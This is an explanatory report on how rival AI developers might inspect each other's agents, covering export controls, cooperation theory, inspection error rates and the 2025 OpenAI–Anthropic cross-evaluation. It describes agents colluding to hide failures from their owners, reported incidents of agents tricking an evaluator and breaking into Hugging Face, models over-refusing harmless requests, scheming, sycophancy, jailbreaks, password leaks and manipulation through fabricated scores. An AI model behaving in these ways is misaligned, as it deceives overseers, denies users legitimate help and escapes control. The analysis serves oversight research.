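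Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service both hid weapons work and protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war in 2003. This is a bit too strong, because they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to avoid permanent inspectors.

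The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large arms races, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political uncertainty, from changes such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make rivals more willing to reach agreements, sometimes with intensive verification.

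### Whether AI is a harder case than weapons

Coe and Vaynman argue that a capability is hard to monitor if it is small, quick to produce, or similar to something civilian, and dangerous to open to inspectors if other secrets are kept in the same place. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for these reasons.

The same AI model weights can answer customers' emails and look for flaws in an enemy's network, and switching from one to the other may take only a new system prompt. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the valuable civilian ones. Models also have a problem that most weapons don't. Someone who inspects a missile factory may learn how the missile works, but someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself.

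Data centres, like warships, are large and slow to build, so satellites can find them without anyone's permission. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are being used for a weapons programme or a commercial service such as film recommendations. Two states might therefore be able to use their own intelligence to verify a limit on the number of data centres, but a limit on what the models do would need inspectors or some substitute for them.

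Models are easier to inspect than military bases in one respect, because they can be moved. A state can't separate a missile base from its other secrets, but it could put a copy of a model on an isolated computer that holds nothing else and let inspectors work there. The inspectors would never see the building where the army uses the model, though the weights would still need protection.

The difficulty of inspection also depends on what the inspectors need to find out. If they have to rule out every secret military use of AI in a country, AI is probably harder to inspect than missiles, since they might have to look almost everywhere. If they only want to know how one agent will behave in one kind of dealing, as in the disk-space example, they can ignore nearly everything else the state owns. That should make an agreement easier to reach, provided that inspectors can answer the narrower question.

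### When showing a model counts as an export

Even if A is willing to take these risks, the law may not let it. Under US export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if this happens inside the United States (a "deemed export"). The regulations cover conversations and visual inspection as well as files. If A's training code is controlled, A may need a licence before it shows the code to a Chinese engineer from B.

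The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first export controls specifically for model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the controls covered closed models whose training took at least 10^26 computer operations, and required a licence to export their weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the country was on a short list. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model. Publishing a more powerful model would therefore have exempted more closed ones. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule.

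BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) could also bring weights produced abroad under US law because of the equipment used to make them. It exempted certain permanent employees from the deemed-export requirement, but a visiting inspector would be unlikely to qualify.

In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) noted that BIS had not specifically addressed what would happen to the controls on weights. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, found that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force then, although nobody was enforcing it.

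Commerce went much further on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce exempted Anthropic's employees and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5, and it withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

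The letter treated remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had taken the opposite view of software that customers use over the internet. Mayer Brown considers the new position legally novel, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. If the position stands, even black-box testing by a foreign inspector could require a licence, although it would reveal neither weights nor code.

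BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in a new rule on advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). This seems to have removed the only US control written specifically for weights. The general controls on technology remain, so A's lawyers would have to check whether they cover anything A plans to show. Commerce can also send another letter, which might reach a company shortly before an inspection it has arranged.

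The new rule covers remote access to computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China and certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most inspections would need far fewer chips, but if A and a Chinese rival wanted to test their largest models in a shared data centre abroad, they would have to check their chip use against the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, since the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export.

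### The security case against secrecy

Secrecy can also make a country less safe. Before the 2003 war, American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The lack of evidence did not reassure them because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things, and senior officials took Iraq's refusal to open its presidential palaces to inspectors as a sign of guilt. If a state refuses to let anyone look at its AI systems, its rivals may likewise assume that it has something far more dangerous than it does, and speed up their own work in response.

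Secrecy can also hide real dangers. Commerce acted against Anthropic after a US company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Outsiders could not have given that warning about a model they had never heard of. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Commerce did not publish its order or its reasons, so other developers could not use the order to tell whether their own models had the same problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that private orders of this kind leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

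These arguments show that refusing inspection creates security risks of its own, which an official who thinks only about theft will overlook. That doesn't mean a government should accept every inspection. Iraq's secrecy helped bring about a war, but the inspections it resisted had given its enemies access.

Officials may also exaggerate how much an inspection would reveal. The Soviet military resisted missile inspections for years on security grounds. Coe and Vaynman report that in the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership examined these objections and concluded that they served more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The leadership then accepted inspections that might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power.

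## Fear of exploitation, and how much each side needs to see

A developer that reads a rival's agent can use what it learns against the rival in the same negotiation the inspection was meant to make safer, even if the rival never meant to cheat. Suppose developer A's agent is selling used servers to developer B's agent. A will accept anything above $60 per server, B will pay up to $100, and neither knows the other's limit. If the two agents haggle equally well, they should settle near $80. But if B's agent first reads A's agent, including the system prompt that states A's minimum, it can offer $61 and wait, because A still does better by accepting than by walking away. A then loses about $19 per server, even though its agent was honest throughout.

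The economics paper *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies dealings of this type, in which a party that learns the other's circumstances sets terms that the other is only just willing to accept. It also finds that merely being able to show evidence can leave a party worse off than having none to show. This could happen, for example, through what economists call unraveling. A seller with a minimum of $95 would want to prove it, since otherwise the buyer may hold out for $80. Buyers then assume that a seller who proves nothing has a lower minimum, which gives a seller at $90 a reason to prove hers too, and so on for sellers with lower minimums. Once inspection is available, A may have to choose between showing its minimum and having B guess it.

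Letting A read B's agent as well would help only if B's agent contains something equally useful. If B's purchasing manager approves every price by phone, the $100 figure is in her head, so A's inspectors won't find it.

A could also take the $60 out of the prompt and instruct its agent to refuse anything below $80. A might then want B to read the prompt, because a refusal works better if the other side knows about it. But if B has instructed its agent to pay no more than $70, the agents won't agree on a price, even though both companies would have gained from a sale.

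Owners can delete an agent's price limit before an inspection, but the agent may still have weaknesses they don't know about. With white-box access, a commercial rival could find inputs that make the agent fail and save them for a later negotiation, just as a state could save them for a war.

### Disclosure on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries close to war over some territory. Country 1 thinks Country 2's army is probably weak, so it offers a split that gives Country 2 too little for a strong country to accept. If Country 2 is strong, it refuses and they fight, and both lose something by fighting. Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors assess its army. But the inspectors would also find out which of two places is its weak point, and Country 1 could attack there. Without inspectors,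 Country 1 wouldn't risk such an attack, because it would have to guess the place and would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So Country 2 may prefer to keep the inspectors out and fight, even though it could prove its strength at any time.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure depend on what the other side has bound itself to do. Each side submits a device, which could be a computer program, that selects its owner's actions and determines whether to reveal its owner's secrets. Both decisions can depend on the other side's device. Country 2's device would reveal the army's strength and the weak point only if Country 1's device is bound to offer a fair split and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, it would reveal nothing and select whatever action holds Country 1 to the lowest payoff.

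They prove that devices like these can sustain any achievable outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure for itself while the others punish it and keep their secrets from it. That includes any such outcome that can't be improved for one side without hurting another. In their first version, a device recognises only the exact devices that the sides agreed on, much like Tennenholtz's programs that compare texts. They then give a version in ordinary programs that doesn't need an exact match, although a side might gain a very small amount by deviating.

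In the server sale, A's agent would reveal the $60 only to a buyer's agent that is bound to pay the midpoint of the two true limits, and B's agent would reveal the $100 on the same terms. The price is then $80. Such a rule normally fails because each side exaggerates. A claims a minimum of $90, B claims a maximum of $70, and no sale takes place. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can avoid all such failures while the limits stay private. Their result doesn't apply to DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, because there a side can withhold its limit but can't misstate it.

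A still has to verify that B's agent is bound by the rule. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that schemes like this require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. The objection is fair, but a rule for using someone else's information is usually less sensitive than the information itself. B loses little by showing A the rule "pay the midpoint". It is harder to show that a neural network will follow it. B might do better to put the rule in a small conventional program that receives A's figure, calculates the price and never passes the figure to the model. B's staff must not be able to read the figure either, or they will use it next time. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on what agents could achieve with extreme transparency, and say that current systems don't have these abilities.

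### From the whole text to a single fact

How much does A's agent have to see before it can safely cooperate? Tennenholtz's original program, later called CliqueBot, needs the other program's entire text, but only checks whether it matches its own. Critch and colleagues study a more flexible program called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), or DupocBot in later work. It reads the other program and searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no program can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

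Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that both searches would fail and both programs would defect. The cooperation follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if it is provable that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then the statement itself is provable. A proof that the DupocBots cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

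The same theorem makes two CupodBots defect against each other, although CupodBot looks friendlier because it cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. They defect because a proof of defection would make itself true. Duclaux and colleagues proved, for the proof system they use, that when a DupocBot meets a CupodBot, the DupocBot defects and the CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues take the CupodBot result as a warning that two institutions may be getting along only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. A thorough inspection could then start the conflict it was meant to prevent. They suggest that institutions about to open up first adopt DupocBot's policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will.

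DupocBot reads all of the other program, but its decision depends only on whether that program will cooperate with it. If someone it could rely on had already done the search, a yes or no from them would be enough. Critch and colleagues imagine institutions doing something similar with a "cooperative affidavit". Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, then attach their records to a signed statement that both institutions will cooperate. The statement isn't a contract, and nobody enforces it. If it works, it's because each institution's own policy is to cooperate once it knows the other will.

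However, DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate. It will defect against a perfectly cooperative program whose code is too tangled for a short proof, and a neural network with billions of weights is likely to be more tangled than any program a person would write. The theory developed by Duclaux and colleagues deals with very small programs, and they admit that much work remains before it applies to large language models.

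### One number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, agents see much less than the full text. Before choosing, each agent receives a single number that indicates how differently the two agents would make the decision. The agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold its owner has set.

The disk-space payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 against 0 if only one defects) show why this can work even with an inaccurate number. Suppose the number each agent sees is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both companies set their threshold at 1, the gap is zero and both agents always cooperate. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its agent defects more often, the gap becomes 0.1. A's agent then sees a number above 0.9, and defects, 20% of the time. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, so A gains 0.2 on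 average. But B's agent now sees a number above 1, and defects, 10% of the time. A loses 3 each time that happens, or 0.3 on average, so lowering the threshold leaves A worse off by 0.1 on average.

In theory, the number can be just 0 or 1 and still support every outcome that full transparency supports. In the proof, it is 0 only when the other side has submitted exactly the agreed policy, so whoever produces the number for the rivals has to know both policies in full, even though the rivals see almost nothing of each other.

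The same paper tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers trained two networks in turn, each to do as well as it could against the other, both generally ended up defecting. When they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average score was about -2.8, where full cooperation gives -1 and full defection gives -5. The networks had unlearned some of their initial cooperation as training went on.

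Language models respond to similarity scores without special training, though not always sensibly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma and collected ten decisions at each score. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but never cooperated at 100%. A score that leads A's agent to cooperate may therefore not have the same effect on B's.

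Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models how the score had supposedly been produced. In some runs, the stated method was comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. In the earlier test, three models had cooperated after hearing only that a score existed but was unavailable. The researchers warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores. If B can make up the score that A's agent sees, B doesn't need to hide anything else. Having the agents judge similarity themselves may not help much either. On a very hard exam where the models' answers often differed, models that saw each other's answers and explanations still rated themselves as quite similar.

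### Between nothing and everything

Duclaux and colleagues vary how much information each program gets about the other. In their model, a program receives a list of the programs the other side might have submitted, with a probability for each, rather than the other program's text. Under full transparency, the list gives 100% to the program the other side submitted. With no transparency, the list is the same whatever the other side submitted.

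DupocBot needs a small change to work with such a list. The new version searches for a proof that each program on the list would cooperate with it, adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds one, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold the researchers call caution. With caution at 0.8, it cooperates if it is at least 80% likely to be facing a program that would cooperate with it. Unlike the original, it can be exploited by a defector that looks enough like a cooperator.

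One of their theorems provides a useful test for any inspection. If each owner can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the programs can achieve only what players with no information could, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Even ten thousand pages of documentation from A would give B no assurance if A could make its agent defect without altering a page. Duclaux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to black-box tests, which deter cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from a real encounter.

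The researchers ran experiments with eight small programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. In some runs the programs received information about behaviour, based on how often two programs act differently against the same opponents. In others they received information about how similar their code was. The researchers measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removed. At each level of transparency, they worked out which combinations of programs were stable. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

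Cooperation rose abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and information about behaviour, every stable combination led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative combination became stable, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 when the information was about code. When programs required certainty, only full transparency was enough. At a few low levels of transparency, the populations cycled without settling.

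Moderately cautious agents can cooperate on much less than full disclosure, which is encouraging for companies that want to show as little as possible. But the figures won't apply to real systems. A transparency of 0.48 means that the information removes about half the uncertainty about which of eight known programs the other side submitted, which is very different from seeing half of a model's weights. A developer that trains a new model hasn't picked it from a list. The sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cooperation no longer begins at a single point.

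### How accurate an inspection has to be

Real inspections sometimes fail honest agents and pass dishonest ones. A simple calculation, using common payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows how many of each mistake the two sides can tolerate. Each side gets *R* = 3 if both cooperate and *P* = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets *T* = 5 and the other gets *S* = 0.

A and B each inspect the other's program once. An honest program cooperates if the other program passes inspection and defects if it fails. A defector always defects. Let *n* be the chance that an inspection wrongly fails an honest program, and *f* the chance that it wrongly passes a defector.

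Suppose both programs are honest and *n* is 0.1. There is an 81% chance that both inspections pass and each side gets 3. There is a 9% chance that only A's program cooperates, which gives A nothing, and a 9% chance that only B's does, which gives A 5. In the remaining 1% of cases both inspections fail and each side gets 1. A's average payoff is

*R*(1 − *n*)² + (*T* + *S*)*n*(1 − *n*) + *Pn*² = 2.43 + 0.45 + 0.01 = 2.89

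If A submits a defector instead, it gets 5 if B's inspection wrongly passes it, which happens with probability *f*, and 1 otherwise. On average it gets 1 + 4*f*. A therefore does better by being honest if 1 + 4*f* is less than 2.89, or if *f* is below about 0.47, so an inspection that misses 40% of defectors would still make honesty the better choice.

Being inspected also causes losses, such as the $19 per server that A lost or the secrets that B's engineers take home. Without inspection, both sides would defect and get 1 each, so inspection is worth having only if each side's loss from being inspected is below 2.89 − 1 = 1.89. This loss doesn't affect the choice between honesty and defection, because B inspects A's program in either case.

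| Honest programs wrongly failed (*n*) | Honest side's payoff | Honesty pays if *f* is below | Largest acceptable loss from being seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.31 | 1.25 |

When both sides are honest, *f* doesn't affect their payoffs. Once an inspection catches enough defectors to make honesty the better choice, looking more deeply only adds to the loss from being seen. Suppose a white-box inspection misses 5% of defectors and causes each side a loss of 2 from being seen, while a lighter inspection misses 40% and causes a loss of 0.5, and both have *n* = 0.1. The white-box inspection leaves each side with 0.89, which is less than it would get without any inspection. The lighter one leaves each side with 2.39.

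In the example, A is sure that B is honest. If A is unsure, the limit on *f* is much stricter. When *f* is 0.4, A does better by being honest only if B is at least 58% likely to be honest. When *f* is 0.2, B needs to be only about 16% likely to be honest. The limit is also stricter if being exploited is worse than getting nothing. If *S* is −5, for example, *f* must be below 0.36.

It also treats *f* as a fixed number that both sides know. A company that intends to defect will try to make its program pass, so the relevant error rate is the one for defectors built to deceive this particular inspection, and perhaps nobody can measure that rate beforehand. It also assumes that the two inspections make their mistakes independently. This matters less, because the honest payoff would drop only to 2.80 if they always failed honest programs at the same time. Finally, it assumes that the two sides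 meet only once and that the program that passes inspection is the one that plays.

Each side must also be bound to act on the result. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows why, using games in which one player moves first and gains from committing to a choice that the other player sees. It finds that this advantage disappears if the second player's view of the choice is even slightly noisy. A second player who already feels certain what the first has chosen will dismiss any surprising observation as an error, so the first player can no longer influence the second. Something similar could happen to A and B. If B is certain that A is honest, B will attribute a failed inspection to error and may prefer to overlook it for the sake of future business. Once A realises this, it can defect safely. In the example, the programs apply the rule automatically, so neither company can decide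 to overlook a failure.

### Collusion against the principals

Cooperation between the agents could also harm the companies that own them. Suppose A's and B's agents run the shared disk pool together, and each has orders to report the other if it loses files. An agent that reports gets credit, and the agent it reports gets less freedom. If neither reports, both carry on as before and the companies never learn about the lost files. Between the agents, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping quiet. This assumes the agents care about something other than their instructions, such as their own freedom to operate, but the companies have them report on each other to guard against that possibility.

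Duclaux and colleagues interpret their own experiments this way, with oversight breaking down at the transparency level where full cooperation appears. The error-rate calculation also applies to collusion between the agents. If the agents had the payoffs in the example, they could profitably collude once each could recognise more than about 53% of the partners that would betray it, so the companies would want the agents' recognition rate to stay below that.

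There is some evidence that AI agents work together against the people checking them. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents of 2026, which describe agents working together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. But the agents were all OpenAI's, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether rival companies' agents would do the same, and they don't show that the agents cooperated because they could inspect one another.

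Refusing inspection would not remove the danger of collusion. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and two rivals that rent the same model already have similar agents. Those agents might cooperate just because they know they are similar, without inspecting each other.

Still, the risk is a reason to limit what an inspection covers and who receives the result. A's agent may need to know that B's agent will open its disks. It doesn't need to know how B's agent would respond to a suggestion that they both keep quiet about lost files, and free access to B's weights could help it find out. The companies should therefore agree in advance on the question the inspection will answer, and give the agents only the answer. The broader findings, including any sign that an agent would collude, should go to people at both companies, who share an interest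 in knowing about it.

An owner can change anything outside the scope of a narrow inspection without being noticed. Such an inspection gives good assurance about the disks but none about prices, so the companies shouldn't treat a pass on one as a pass on the other. If the agents do the inspecting, they could also use their exchange of questions and answers to reach an agreement of their own, and that exchange may be too long or technical for anyone to follow. A company that lets its agent examine a rival's should keep a full record of the exchange and have someone other than the two agents read it.

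## Testing a competitor's model directly

The simplest way for A to find out how B's agent behaves is to have its own engineers test it. If B sells access to the agent, they need only an account. B can also give them more access than a customer gets, for example by switching off some filters or letting them test the agent before release.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind. Both companies published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

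| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | The public API (the interface programmers use to send a model requests) | The same |
| What the owner relaxed | Some safety filters outside the model | The same |
| Reasoning text | Unavailable | Read and quoted |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |

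Neither company had access to the other's weights or training data through the API. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, was not yet available. Anthropic also left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work well with the API that model needed. Both companies tested models rather than finished products such as ChatGPT, which add their own instructions and filters. The results therefore provide little information about deployment details.

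Although the terms were the same, OpenAI could see more than Anthropic. OpenAI read Claude's reasoning and published extracts, while Anthropic had to drop any test that depended on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Two companies that promise each other "API access" may therefore get unequal access.

Anthropic did most of its testing with an agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. The agent invented situations, wrote system prompts and played the user. Another Claude model graded the conversations, usually without being told which model it was grading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with serious crimes more readily than Anthropic expected, including shopping for nuclear materials and planning terrorist attacks. The system prompts encouraged this, but a plain request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests,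 though it refused harmless requests more often (about 4% of extreme scenarios, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4). Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on the easier version, but OpenAI also published a case in which Opus 4 recognised the trick, reasoned that it should not reveal the password, and then revealed it. A buyer negotiating with a seller's agent would want to know about such lapses if the agent's system prompt contained its minimum price.

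In another test, the models had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving the answer. The hardest prompt, from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, fooled all but one model. On questions of fact with no web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. OpenAI also ran each model 100 times through each of 13 invented situations that tempted it to cheat or lie. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, and the two companies' models performed almost the same overall.

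### Errors in testing someone else's model

Neither company wanted precise comparisons drawn from these results, and with good reason. Anthropic's testing software was built for Claude and made the other models call tools by writing special tags in ordinary text, which they were not used to. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. In tests of covert sabotage, the software also discarded hidden reasoning between turns. Claude did much better at sabotage than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in capability under these conditions.

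OpenAI had a similar problem with its jailbreak test, which used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they found that the automatic grader had often marked safe replies as failures, and more often for Claude than for the other models. They concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap.

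Neither mistake required bad intent. OpenAI's grader made Claude look less safe than it was, while Anthropic's software probably made OpenAI's models look safer in the sabotage tests, because a model that loses its reasoning between turns is also worse at sabotage. OpenAI's scheming tests may also have favoured Claude, because OpenAI's staff had developed most of them by attacking the company's own smaller models, whose weaknesses Claude might not share. A tester unfamiliar with a rival's model can therefore misjudge it by running it incorrectly, or miss faults because it doesn't know where to attack.

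The companies had some protection against a deliberately unfair result. Each ran the same tests on its own models, which made it harder to present a shared fault as the rival's alone. They also exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings. Each was about to be judged by the other, which discourages a hostile report but could also encourage both sides to be lenient. The published criticisms were fairly blunt, so there is no obvious sign that either side was lenient.

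Testing also gives the tester material that could help it compete. The conversations behind Anthropic's main scores contain about 26,000 replies from the models under test (16 in each of 1,000 conversations and 40 in each of 250 longer ones). That is more than enough for a small attempt at distillation, although replies about drug recipes and delusions would be unusual training data. The list of tricks that work on the models is probably more valuable to a rival. Publishing the list removes the tester's private advantage but also reveals the tricks to everyone else.

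For companies A and B, which share disk space, a more basic gap in the exercise is that neither report includes a test of how a model treats another company's agent when the model could gain by cheating. Company A could use API access to run B's model through thousands of disk-sharing games, but without B's system prompt it would be testing a different agent from the one it will meet.

Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They think publishing the tests for anyone to use would scale better. OpenAI found its tests fairly straightforward to run and wanted more standard tools. Once tests are published, however, a developer can train its model to pass them.

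### How Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API at the start of August 2025, after the joint tests had finished but before the results appeared. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train competing models or reverse engineer the service.

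OpenAI replied that comparing one's models with other companies' is standard in the industry and improves safety. It said it respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds, citing Wired, that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and dangerous subjects such as self-harm.

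The two companies may both have been describing the same work accurately. In one afternoon, OpenAI's engineers can use the same account to compare how models respond to someone who mentions self-harm, which is a safety test, and how they write code, which shows where GPT-5 has to improve. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would qualify.

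Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut most of the access to Claude held by Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan mentioned a shortage of computing power, but also said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. A company that depends on a rival's commercial terms for access can lose that access for reasons unrelated to how it ran its tests.

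A may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings if B can close the account whenever it likes. Rivals that want a serious test would need a separate agreement that names the permitted work and the staff who may do it, and guarantees access for a fixed period whatever the tester finds.

### Musk's proposal for review before release

In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading AI companies review one another's most advanced models before release. He told The Economist that they should hold a call on safety and security every few weeks, and give competitors a week or two of early access to major new models. CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview* reports that rivals would flag risks, and the government would step in only if the developer failed to deal with a serious one. Musk argued that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to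 judge whether a model was fit for release.

In September, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk returned to the idea that rival developers should test each other's models. This time he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies, according to Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk : les IA les plus avancées* (2026) adds that rivals would use their own tests, especially for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and could publish any problem the developer had not fixed. Musk admitted that nobody could impose such a scheme on China.

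Neither outlet reports that any of the companies accepted. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, notes that they don't share unreleased models with each other, and that xAI is not a member. Outside testing in general has much wider support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July that everyone at the frontier agreed on testing by third parties, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But it doesn't follow that they would give an unreleased model to a rival.

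Early access is more useful to a competitor than access to a model already on sale. B would learn what A is about to launch and roughly when, and could bring its own launch forward or prepare an advertisement about A's weak points. Two weeks is also only half the minimum that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. Automated tests could fit into that time, since one of Anthropic's agents in the 2025 exercise finished each investigation in about half an hour, but people need longer to check whether the results are real.

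B also gains if A's launch is late. Under Musk's scheme B can't block it, but a public warning from a famous competitor would have some of the same effect. To limit the damage from a false alarm, B could be required to submit its tests before seeing the model, run them on its own models as well, and give A the full transcripts and a few days to reply. If they still disagreed, someone with no stake in the launch could repeat the test. With five or six reviewers, an accusation that only one could reproduce would also be less persuasive.

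Musk compared his plan with the way the American film industry regulates itself through its trade association, the MPA (formerly the MPAA). The comparison somewhat weakens his case, because the association has a board of parents rate films instead of letting studios rate each other's. The ratings would command less respect if a studio could give a rival's film an adults-only rating.

### Giving rivals the models used inside a company

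Musk's review would happen before a model's public release, but a developer may use a model internally for months before then. Such a review could come too late to prevent accidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

A more radical proposal, internal model transparency, would cover them. Once a laboratory's own staff began using a model, the laboratory would have to give researchers at other laboratories access to the same model. The main aim is to weaken the race to automate AI research, and safety testing is a side benefit. Suppose laboratory A has the best coding model and uses it to build a better science model than laboratory B's. If B can use A's coding model too, A loses that advantage and has less reason to rush. B may even build the better science model if it has good scientific data of its own to combine with A's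 tool.

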